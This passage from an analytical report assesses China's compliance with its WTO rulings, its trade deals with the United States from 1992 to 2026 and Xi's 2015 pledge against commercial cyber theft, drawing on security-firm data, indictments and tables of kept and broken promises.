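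Webster's description fits this case closely, since China rewrote its reasons for the duties and kept charging them. In other disputes, duties also lasted two years on American cars, three on European X-ray scanners, and more than seven on American chicken.

But Zhou's comparison with other members is also most persuasive here. The United States long used "zeroing", a calculation method that inflates anti-dumping duties, despite a series of rulings against it. Prusa and Vermulst (2014) considered the rulings on Chinese steel duties justified, but thought China might benefit from them in the end, because the judges had set standards of evidence that other countries, including the United States, had probably failed to meet when imposing duties on Chinese goods.

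### The patent award of 2025

A later WTO case concerned standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet an industry standard such as 5G. From 2020 Chinese courts issued anti-suit injunctions, which barred the owners of such patents from suing in other countries while a Chinese case was under way. A court in Wuhan threatened to fine the American company InterDigital 1 million yuan a day if it pursued the phone maker Xiaomi in court elsewhere.

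The EU complained in February 2022. JD Supra's *EU v China* records that a panel accepted that China had an anti-suit injunction policy but rejected most of the EU's other claims. The EU appealed under the interim arrangement. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* (2025) explains that the arbitrators largely reversed the panel on 21 July 2025, holding that a WTO member may not frustrate how other members protect and enforce patents on their own territory. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the award departed from the accepted reading of the WTO's intellectual property agreement. If China had stayed out of the interim arrangement, it could have avoided this loss by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

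China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had issued a notice withdrawing the antisuit policy on 23 September 2025, two months after the award. According to ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026), the withdrawal included that qualification, so China did not admit that there had been a policy. The European Commission claimed a win but said it would keep monitoring Chinese courts because the policy had never been written down, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026).

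The evidence so far suggests that Chinese courts have changed their conduct. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (April 2026), a specialist's assessment, found no new Chinese injunctions of this kind since the ruling, but called implementation partial. It reported that ordinary searches of the court's websites did not turn up the notice, even though the case was partly about unpublished court decisions. Chinese judicial publications also continued to praise the old injunctions. One reason the courts are reluctant to renounce them may be that British and European courts have begun issuing similar orders against each other.

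A second EU case, still under way, challenges Chinese courts' practice of setting worldwide royalty rates for patents, including foreign ones, without both sides' consent. The WTO set up a panel for it in March 2026. If China loses, a change in conduct may be harder to confirm than the end of the injunctions. A company barred from suing abroad has good reason to say so publicly, but one that accepts a low royalty to avoid a Chinese judgment may settle in private.

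## Trade deals with the United States, 1992 to 2026

China's direct trade deals with the United States have no panels or judges to rule on disputes. When the United States thought China was breaking a deal, it decided the matter itself and threatened tariffs. The three main rounds of deals are the intellectual property agreements of the 1990s, the Phase One agreement of 2020 and the truce that began in late 2025.

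### Intellectual property, 1992–96

In the early 1990s Chinese factories copied American music, films, software and medicines on a large scale, and Chinese law did little to forbid it. The US Trade Representative opened an inquiry in 1991 and listed about $1.5 billion of Chinese goods as possible targets for tariffs. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 January 1992, just as the American deadline ran out.

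The memorandum mostly required changes to China's laws. China agreed to grant patents on medicines and chemicals, protect trade secrets, and join the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. It joined the convention in October 1992. An amended patent law took effect in January 1993, and a law covering trade secrets followed in December 1993. China therefore kept its main promises of 1992 within two years.

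The copying continued, and American officials counted 29 Chinese plants that could press 75 million compact discs a year, for a home market of about 5 million. In February 1995 the United States announced 100% tariffs on just over $1 billion of Chinese goods. On February 26, the day the tariffs were due to start, China accepted a detailed enforcement plan. China promised six months of intensive raids, local task forces, border searches and a code on each disc identifying the plant that pressed it.

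A year later, American officials said that more than 30 plants were running and prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of goods. The two sides reached a third agreement on 17 June 1996, again on the day of the deadline. By then China had closed 15 plants, and Washington dropped the tariffs.

The closures cut China's exports of pirated discs, but much of the production moved to Macau and Hong Kong, and smugglers brought the discs back into China. In the early 2000s the software industry still estimated that more than 90% of the business software in use in China was pirated. The industry had an interest in a high figure, but pirated software was common in Chinese cities.

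### Why central promises failed in the cities

The political scientist Andrew Mertha studied this gap between law and enforcement in *The Politics of Piracy* (2005). American negotiators dealt with ministries in Beijing, which could get a law drafted and passed quickly. Local offices were responsible for enforcing it. They took professional guidance from the national agency above them, but the city or county government paid their staff and chose their heads. If a copying plant brought the city jobs and taxes, city officials had good reason to leave it alone.

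Enforcement was weakest for copyright. The national copyright agency shared its staff with the authority for press and publishing, and it had little presence below the provincial level. American tariff threats could prompt a campaign of raids, but the raids died down once the threat passed.

Mertha found that trademarks were better enforced. Two agencies with large local staffs, one responsible for commerce and the other for product quality, competed for cases against counterfeiters. Foreign companies hired private investigators and took the evidence straight to local officials. This steady local pressure improved enforcement more than US threats did, although many counterfeiters paid a small fine and started again.

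Weak control and weak interest probably both contributed to China's poor enforcement. Beijing closed 15 plants when tariffs were hours away, which can be cited against Mertha's account as evidence that it could enforce the law when it wanted to, but a few dozen known factories are much easier to supervise than many thousands of market stalls. Priorities also mattered, since the authorities were noticeably better at keeping politically banned books out of the same shops. Neither weak control nor weak interest excuses China in law, because a city government's acts count as the state's.

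In a 2005 article, Mertha and Robert Pahre treated partial implementation as something both governments could anticipate while they bargained. It is also hard to prove that poor enforcement breaches an agreement. The United States complained to the WTO that China set the threshold for prosecuting pirates too high, but a panel ruled in 2009 that the United States had not proved its case.

### The Phase One purchases

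The Phase One agreement, signed on 15 January 2020, ended a round of tariff increases that began after USTR's 2018 finding on technology transfer. China agreed to buy more US goods and services over two years and to make lasting changes to its rules. Its record on the purchases is very different from its record on the rule changes.

China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) divides the extra amount into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm goods.

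Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked China's purchases month by month. He added the promised increases to American exports to China in 2017, then compared the total with the exports recorded in American statistics. In *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022), he put the commitment at $502.4 billion and the purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57% of the commitment. China reached 83% of its target for farm goods, 59% for manufactured goods, 52% for services and 37% for energy.

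Other counts agree closely. The Congressional Research Service also gives about 57% overall, and 60% for goods alone. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) uses a larger commitment of more than $535 billion and finds a shortfall of over $217 billion. That shortfall exceeds the $200 billion in extra purchases China had promised, so on USTR's figures too, China bought none of the extra and less than it would have at the 2017 rate.

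There are three main excuses for the shortfall, and nobody has measured exactly how much each explains. The pandemic is the most obvious, since China locked down Wuhan eight days after the signing. It hit services hardest because Chinese tourists and many students could not travel. Services made up roughly a third of the total shortfall, and the pandemic plausibly explains most of that third. It explains less of the shortfall in goods, because China's total goods imports fell only slightly in 2020 and grew by about 30% in 2021.

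Boeing's troubles also reduced the total. Regulators grounded its 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and China did not take deliveries of the aircraft again until 2024. American aircraft exports to China were worth about $16 billion in 2017. Even if Boeing had sold China nothing in 2020 and 2021, adding $16 billion in sales for each year would have raised Bown's 57% only to about 64%.

The targets were also unrealistic. To meet them in 2021, China would have had to buy about 80% more from the United States than in 2017, and roughly five times as much energy. The energy target was in dollars, so the fall in oil prices in 2020 made it even harder to meet. Most tariffs on both sides stayed in place, and private Chinese companies had no reason to buy expensive American goods to help their government meet its targets. The Congressional Research Service adds that China was deliberately finding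 other suppliers of food and fuel, and that it hurried empty shipping containers home from American ports before exporters there could refill them.

The agreement made some allowance for such difficulties. Market conditions could affect the timing of purchases within a year, and the two governments had to consult if an unforeseeable event caused delays. But neither clause lowered the total China had to buy. China broke the purchase commitment, though the pandemic and the size of the target are reasons to blame it less.

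### The Phase One rule changes

China did much better on commitments it could meet by passing a law or issuing an order. As the agreement required, it amended its patent law in October 2020 to extend patents when officials had delayed granting them. The detailed regulations for these extensions took effect only in January 2024. China also amended its copyright law and its criminal law on trade secrets in 2020.

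Parts of the agreement are specific, including the clauses on trade secrets. Under these, an owner who shows that a rival had access to a secret and used materially the same information can shift the burden of proof to the rival. China had added a version of this rule to its unfair competition law in 2019, during the negotiations. It is much harder to establish whether Chinese judges apply the rule equally to foreign and Chinese owners, and many of the relevant judgments are not public.

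In finance, China removed foreign ownership limits on insurers, securities firms and fund managers by the agreed date of 1 April 2020. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs took full ownership of their Chinese securities businesses the next year. But some promises were modest. According to the Congressional Research Service, China agreed to review licence applications from American card companies but did not commit to approving them.

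On farm trade, USTR and the US Department of Agriculture reported in October 2020 that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments. The administration that had negotiated the deal published this count 11 days before a presidential election, so it had a motive to count generously. American exporters did gain access to the Chinese market for products such as rice and more kinds of beef. China's commitments on genetically modified crops and on hormones and other drugs in meat were the most contested, and they remained in dispute.

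China kept its commitment on beef for a time, then used it as leverage. In March 2025, during a new tariff fight, it let the export registrations of hundreds of American beef plants lapse. It renewed more than 400 of them in May 2026, but about half of the American industry's capacity to slaughter grain-fed cattle remained ineligible, according to HeadTopics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny*, which carries a Reuters analysis.

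The agreement also banned forced technology transfer, including through informal pressure, although China denied that the practice existed. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials apply such pressure, so compliance with this clause is as hard to judge as compliance with the similar promise in China's WTO accession protocol.

China avoided promising much about subsidies or industrial plans. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who took part in the original talks, said in May 2026 that American negotiators had drafted a broader deal covering such issues. Li (2026) reports in *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices* that China's leaders sent the draft back "redlined". Greer's account counts in favour of China's honesty, because China refused to make promises it did not intend to keep. It also means that China's good record on the rule changes covers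 the parts of the deal it found easiest to accept.

### The American inquiry and China's complaints

Phase One's dispute procedure has no neutral judge. The two governments have 90 days to settle a complaint. If they fail, the complaining side may take "proportionate" action. USTR instead opened an inquiry under Section 301 on 24 October 2025 and did not mention the Phase One procedure in its notice.

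In its notice, USTR said China appeared to have broken commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and finance. It gave no examples apart from the purchase figures, and asked the public for "concrete examples" of specific failures. The notice is therefore good evidence about the purchases, but only weakly supports the other allegations.

The timing also suggests other motives. USTR opened the inquiry six days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Bloomberg's *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs* reports that the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 and that Greer said the administration could use Section 301 to impose new ones.

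USTR does not appear to have announced a result in its Phase One inquiry by the start of December 2026. On 25 November it announced findings, which do not concern Phase One, in separate inquiries into excess factory capacity in 14 economies, including the European Union and Japan. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) puts the proposed tariff on Chinese goods at up to 10% or 20%. USTR could raise it to as much as 40% if talks go badly, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

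In February 2026 China's commerce ministry said the country had met its phase-one trade deal commitments on intellectual property, finance and agriculture on schedule, and had "fully" delivered on expanding trade, according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*. The ministry accused the United States of violating the "spirit" of the agreement by tightening export controls and restricting investment.

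China's claim is partly right about the rules but wrong about the purchases. Its complaint about export controls has a factual basis, since chips and chipmaking machines were among the goods China had agreed to buy, but they were too small a share of the total to explain the shortfall. Phase One also did not require the United States to relax its controls, and the United States cut some tariffs in February 2020 as planned. China's appeal to the spirit of Phase One is not very persuasive, because China rejects American appeals to the spirit of the WTO.

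### Soybeans and other farm goods since 2025

In 2025 new American tariffs and Chinese retaliation pushed some tariff rates above 100%. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce at their meeting in South Korea on 30 October. They did not publish a joint text, and the two governments' accounts of the exact promises differ.

According to the White House, China agreed to buy 12 million tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tons a year from 2026 to 2028. The Associated Press' *USDA data casts doubt on China's soybean purchase promises touted by Trump* (2025) reported that China confirmed only a "consensus" on expanding farm trade. By mid-November, American data showed that China had bought 332,000 tons since the summit.

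China then bought heavily and reached about 12 million tons of soybeans in mid-January 2026. Gu and Cang's *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge* explains that this was after the original date but before a new American deadline at the end of February. The figure came from anonymous traders. Official American data, which lag behind, showed just over 8 million tons on 8 January. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's vice premier had confirmed the purchases to him.

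The only Chinese buyers of American soybeans were the state stockpiler Sinograin and the state trader COFCO, and much of the crop was probably going into state reserves, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China hits 12 million tonnes US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026). Private processors kept buying cheaper beans from Argentina and Brazil. American beans also faced a 13% tariff, and processing them would have meant heavy losses, according to traders quoted by Westcott in *China's purchases of US soybeans stall despite trade truce*.

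By September 2026 China had bought nearly half of the 25 million tons of US soybeans it had promised to buy that year. Sinograin ordered about a million tons in one week shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Reuters' *China buys 1 million tons of US soybeans ahead of Xi visit*. In November China was on track to meet the target. This is good compliance, but the promise was fairly easy to keep because China had imported about 22 million tons from the United States in 2024, before the new tariff fight.

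Other farm purchases have gone much worse. In May 2026 the White House said China would buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods, with a smaller target for the rest of 2026. From January to September China bought $7.2 billion, the lowest figure for those months since 2019, according to the analysis carried by HeadTopics. At that rate it would buy less than $10 billion for the year.

Even so, nobody outside the two governments can say whether China is in breach, because the White House has not explained whether the period began in May or will begin only when China completes some planned tariff cuts. Chinese demand is also weak, since the country has plenty of its own corn, pork and chicken. In October COFCO's futures arm forecast that China would import only about 900,000 tons of American corn in the year from September 2026, compared with almost 20 million tons at the peak in 2021.

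### Rare earths

The current rare-earth dispute began in April 2025, when China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets made from them. China cited national security, so the earlier WTO ruling against its export quotas does not settle whether the licences are legal.

In a joint statement in Geneva in May 2025, China promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. China remained slow to issue export licences, and within weeks Trump accused it of breaking the agreement. China argues that its licensing rules apply to every country and so are not measures against the United States. The statement's wording allows that argument, but China announced the rules two days after Trump announced his tariffs, so it is hard to see the two as unrelated.

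China also had complaints. Just after the Geneva meeting, the United States warned companies against using AI chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, then restricted sales of chip design software to China. In September it extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded on 9 October with much wider controls, covering five more elements and some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

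Under the truce, both sides suspended their latest measures for a year. The White House said China would also issue general licences, effectively removing its earlier controls. China announced only that it was suspending the October rules, and it kept its April 2025 licensing system.

In September 2026 the White House was still seeking a return to "appropriate levels" of rare-earth shipments, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It gave no figure. By November shipments were still far below their levels before the trade war escalated. China has kept its promises under its own account of the truce but not under the American one. Officials can also use licensing to slow exports without changing any published rule. Outsiders can see the monthly customs totals, but not how many applications officials have refused or left waiting.

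### How firm the truce is

At the Washington summit in September, the two leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side, and the White House said China had pledged to buy at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a new Board of Trade, meant to manage such issues, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Six days later, Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers".

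The United States has kept some of its promises. It suspended fees on Chinese ships in November 2025, and in October 2026 it proposed to extend the suspension until 9 January, according to Legal 500's *USTR Proposes 2-Month Extension Of Suspension Of Section 301 Maritime Actions* (2026). But it has also opened new tariff inquiries and tightened limits on AI chip exports. AFP's *China extends probes into US trade barriers until December* reports that China responded to the inquiries with two of its own, which it has extended to 27 December.

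Each government is holding something back in case the other stops keeping its commitments. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says China has learned not to fulfil its side of a deal all at once. That may be sensible bargaining, but it makes slow compliance hard to tell from refusal.

### Which clauses China kept

The clauses that China kept mostly had deadlines, had results that could be counted, were under the central government's control, and required little sacrifice. The table applies these four tests to the main promises.

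| Promise | Dated | Countable | Under central control | Cheap for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intellectual property laws, 1992–93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Closing disc plants, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Fairly | Kept |
| Everyday action against piracy, 1995–96 | No | Hardly | No | No | Mostly not kept |
| Extra purchases, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Broken |
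| Lifting ownership limits in finance, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Kept |
| No pressure to transfer technology, 2020 | No | No | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Soybeans, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | First target met late, second on track |
| Other farm goods, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No | Far behind |
| Rare-earth shipments, 2025–26 | No | No agreed figure | Yes | No | Disputed |

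China's compliance seems to depend mostly on how much it has to give up. Rare-earth exports need only a signature from officials in Beijing, but each licence they grant reduces China's leverage over Washington. Clear targets make failures easy to see and may shame a government into keeping an easy promise, but China missed its Phase One purchase targets by a wide margin even though they had exact figures and deadlines.

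Judgements about which promises were easy for China to keep depend partly on hindsight, because a promise can look easy once it has been kept. The tariff cuts China agreed to on joining the WTO are a useful check, because they exposed protected industries such as carmaking to foreign competition and China still made them on time. The cuts were dated, countable and under central control, and in return China got secure access to the markets of every other member. The United States offered much less for the Phase One purchases, since it kept most of its tariffs in place.

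## The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

Xi Jinping's pledge of 25 September 2015 against commercial cyber theft had no deadline or target figure, and the conduct it ruled out was secret. It also seems to have required fairly little change from China, because the best available count shows Chinese hacking falling for more than a year before the pledge. That makes it hard to say how much the pledge achieved.

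### What the two governments promised

Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the wording of the pledge from a White House fact sheet. China and the United States agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

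Xi did not mention intent when he described the promise, according to the translation in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft* (Wu and Zhang, 2015), in the state-run China Daily, reported simply that both sides had agreed not to conduct or support cybertheft. The Chinese accounts were therefore slightly broader than the American text, which is unusual among China's recent promises to Washington.

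The pledge does not cover spying on governments, although hackers believed to be Chinese had recently stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. It does not mention breaking into power grids or other infrastructure. On the ordinary reading of "cyber-enabled", it also does not cover an engineer who carries designs out of a laboratory. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* adds that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or makers of dual-use technology, because the motive could be national security.

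The United States wanted the pledge to cover only commercial theft because its own agencies hack foreign governments and companies for intelligence. China had called this distinction hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American spying in 2013, but then accepted it in the pledge to Obama and in similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada.

To prove a breach, an accuser has to show that the Chinese government stole the secrets or knowingly supported the theft, and that it meant to help companies. Xi made the government's involvement harder to prove by telling Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but said he expected each government to act when it learned of hacking by private citizens. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a regular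 dialogue and a hotline, but they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

### The pressure before the pledge

American officials had complained privately for years about Chinese hacking. They became more vocal in 2013, after the security firm Mandiant traced a series of thefts to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. These were its first charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. China protested and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

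In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profit from cyber theft. By late summer newspapers reported that his administration had a list of Chinese targets ready. According to Segal and Laskai, the list might have included state-owned enterprises and senior officials, and the sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's highest security officials, to negotiate. The Washington Post later reported that Chinese police had arrested a handful of hackers whom American officials had identified. Obama did not impose the sanctions, but said at a news conference that he would be watching whether "words [are] followed by actions".

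### What the security firms counted

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, was the first to say that China had broken the pledge. It reported 11 attempted intrusions in the three weeks after the pledge (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). The first came on 26 September, before Xi had left the United States. The targets were five technology companies and two drug companies (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). CrowdStrike blocked all the attempts and attributed them to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government.

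Emptywheel's blog post *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) points out that the hackers got nothing, so nobody could see whether they would have passed stolen data to a company. Governments also have security reasons to break into technology firms, and perhaps into drug firms that make vaccines. CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, told eWEEK that the firm had no specific information about who gave the hackers their orders. If Xi gave a new order, three weeks was also a short time for it to reach every hacking unit. The 11 attempts show that hacking had not stopped, but they are weak evidence that China broke the pledge.

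The main measurement is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reviewed break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the networks of American organisations and the rest across 25 other countries. According to Segal and Laskai, the number of compromises per month fell from 60 in February 2013 to under ten in May 2016.

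FireEye's monthly chart shows "active" compromises, so it must count a break-in again in each month that the hackers stay inside. If hackers had broken into 60 new networks a month, the total would have passed 262 by the summer of 2013. The monthly figure can therefore fall because victims are removing hackers, even if new attacks continue at the same rate. Victims also often take months to notice an intrusion, so the figures for the last few months are probably too low.

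FireEye's data came only from its own customers and sensors, though the firm thought this gave a reasonable picture. Because it was gaining customers quickly in these years, it should have found more break-ins if Chinese hacking had stayed constant. The fall in hacking was probably real, but it may have been smaller than the 90% drop over two years reported in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

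Some hacking of companies continued after the pledge. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four companies connected with making semiconductors, though FireEye saw no theft. Another group broke into an American technology company and packaged data on navigation software, apparently to steal it. Navigation software is useful to both airlines and missile designers, and FireEye said it could not classify such cases without knowing who eventually used the data.

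### The fall began before the pledge

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly figures: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Nearly half of the fall had therefore happened by July 2015, two months before Xi and Obama spoke. FireEye saw a further drop just before the visit and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

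The pledge can explain at most the part of the fall that came after September 2015, and even that part might have happened anyway if the earlier trend had continued. Comparing only 2013 with 2016 would wrongly credit the pledge with the whole fall. The fall was somewhat faster after July 2015 than before, which is some evidence that the pledge worked, but the undercount in the final months could produce the same pattern.

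The timing also affects what can be inferred from China's compliance. If Beijing had already decided to hack fewer American companies, it avoided sanctions and saved a summit by promising to continue what it was already doing. Its compliance would not show that it would also keep a promise that required it to give up something it valued.

### The return of the hacking and the APT10 case

American officials agreed for some time that Chinese hacking had declined. Coats (2017), then the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that volumes were "significantly lower" than before September 2015. He attributed this assessment to private security experts, so it was not fully independent of the firms' own reports. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) also found lower volumes, citing both the intelligence agencies and private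 security experts. It added that most of the detected operations against American industry targeted defence contractors or firms that supply computer and communications services, the targets the pledge covers least clearly.

The official US view changed in November 2018. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was asked whether China was violating the agreement and answered "We think they are", Reuters reported. He also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that the question was not black and white. According to Bloomberg, he said the deterioration had come in the previous year. The Trump administration had started a trade war with China in 2018 and had a motive to make the accusation, but CrowdStrike had independently ranked China as the most active state hacker in the first half of that year.

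On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department published its most detailed case, against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a group known as APT10. *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. From about 2014, the group broke into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses. It stole administrators' passwords and used them to enter the clients' networks. It then packed the data it wanted into encrypted archives and moved them through other victims' computers before taking them out.

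The clients were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a mining company, a car parts supplier and a biotechnology firm. Many of these are hard to explain as targets of military or political spying. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the activity violated the 2015 commitment, and noted that many recent victims were in industries that China had listed for promotion in its "Made in China 2025" plan (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain, Australia and other allies issued statements supporting the charge.

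The case is strong on the theft and fairly strong on the link to the state. It is weaker on commercial motive, because the Justice Department's account does not name a Chinese company that received the stolen data. Rosenstein inferred the motive from the choice of victims. Neither defendant appears to have stood trial. The Justice Department's 2021 *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* makes a better case for commercial motive. It accuses three officers from the ministry's Hainan branch. The indictment, also untested in court, alleges thefts up to 2018, including of information meant to help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad.

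At best, China kept the pledge for a time, and only in part. Hacking stayed low for perhaps two years after the pledge, but if the APT10 charges are true, one arm of the state kept stealing from companies throughout that period. China probably broke the pledge later. The remaining doubt is about intent, which mostly has to be inferred from the public evidence.

### Four explanations of the fall

If the pledge caused the fall, hacking should have dropped after September 2015, and thefts from companies should have dropped more than spying on governments. The timing does not fit well, because the decline had begun more than a year earlier. FireEye also found no sign of a coordinated change in how the groups behaved, which an order from China's leaders ought to have produced. The pledge may still have helped to keep hacking down in 2016 and 2017.

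American pressure fits the timing of the decline better. The decline began at about the time of the army officers' indictment, and late in 2015 American officials said the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial hacking as a result, according to a press report reposted by China Watch Canada (2016). The indictment alone seems too small a cause, since it named five men from one unit and FireEye was tracking 72 groups. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, because Obama signed the sanctions order only in April 2015, but it explains why Beijing suddenly wanted an agreement that summer. It may also explain the return of hacking, since by 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on China anyway and Beijing had less to lose.

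Xi's reforms of the army and his anti-corruption campaign could have affected many groups at once. Some army hackers had apparently been using state equipment to steal for private clients, and the campaign made that dangerous. Xi took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, a few months before the decline began. But the main reorganisation, which put the army's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, so it can explain some of the later lull in hacking but not the start of the decline. The reforms are also consistent with hacking having fallen in other countries, where an American indictment was less relevant, as well as in the United States.

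The explanation least flattering to China is that it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the MSS. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing "just intended to stop getting caught". Later indictments support this explanation. The 2014 charges named army officers, while the main cases over commercial secrets since 2018 have named the ministry's branches in Tianjin, Guangdong, Hainan and elsewhere. APT10 also began its campaign against computer service companies in about 2014, just as the army's activity was falling, although the group had been stealing from technology companies since about 2006. But if China had only hidden the thefts better, they should have continued at about the same level, and American intelligence agencies, which can see more than private firms, still reported lower volumes in 2018, though they could have missed some thefts.

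As Chinese break-ins at American targets declined, Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab saw a surge in Chinese spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to NDTV. China could still hack, so disruption inside its army cannot fully explain the decline. It had either new priorities or a reason to be careful with the United States.

These explanations are compatible. Most likely, the indictment and Xi's reforms started the decline, the threat of sanctions produced the pledge, and the MSS took over part of the hacking. Public evidence does not show how much each contributed, but the pledge itself is the least likely cause of the decline.

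### Later campaigns judged against the pledge

The Chinese hacking campaigns that have most alarmed American officials since 2023 are mostly outside the pledge. Hackers whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon hid in the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies. American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had kept some of this access for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The hackers were not after trade secrets. Their conduct is closer to what is covered by a set of voluntary UN norms, which China also supported in 2015. Those norms forbid deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but so far the hackers seem only to have prepared to do so.

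In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which became public in 2024, hackers broke into at least nine American phone companies. They collected call records, listened to some politicians' calls and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. This was large-scale spying of a kind the pledge did not prohibit.

It is harder to judge whether hacking by contractors violates the pledge. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and employees of the company i-Soon. Prosecutors said i-Soon sold the contents of hacked email accounts to Chinese police and intelligence offices. Many of its targets were dissidents and foreign governments, which the pledge does not protect. Other hackers steal for themselves with official tolerance. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security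 Charged* alleges that two men targeted business secrets and COVID-19 research, partly for the ministry and partly for their own profit. If officers knew about the private thefts and protected the men, that could count as knowing support.

The accusations about AI differ in how the material was taken. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while he was setting up a business in China. He copied files that his job allowed him to open. Calling that cyber-enabled theft would stretch the pledge, and Ding was not a government employee. The October 2026 sanctions on five Chinese companies over Google's AI technology raise the same questions of who took the secrets, how, and with whose knowledge.

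American developers also accuse Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, but whether it was theft of intellectual property is less clear, because the companies collected answers the service gives its users and did not break in to take the model itself. The pledge would apply only if this was theft and the Chinese government knowingly supported it.

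The pledge would clearly cover hacking an AI laboratory to help a Chinese competitor. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike (2026) says that China "runs cyberespionage as industrial policy" to close its gap in AI. Another of the firm's announcements, CrowdStrike (2026), gives less specific examples. One group attacked mail systems that might give access to government communications, and another tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations. These examples show that China-linked hackers target technology companies, but not that any AI secret reached a Chinese developer.

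| Episode | Alleged conduct | Covered by the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| APT10, to 2018 | State-linked theft from companies in many industries | Yes, if the aim was to help Chinese companies |
| Hainan officers, to 2018 | Theft of research and of information to help state firms win contracts | Yes, for thefts after September 2015 |
| Volt Typhoon | Hidden access to infrastructure | No |
| Salt Typhoon | Spying through phone companies | No |
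| i-Soon | Hacked emails sold to police and intelligence offices | Mostly no |
| Google's AI secrets (Ding) | Copying by an employee | No, on the ordinary reading |
| Distillation of AI models | Companies collecting a rival model's answers | Only if it is theft and the government knowingly supports it |

### China's denials and counter-accusations

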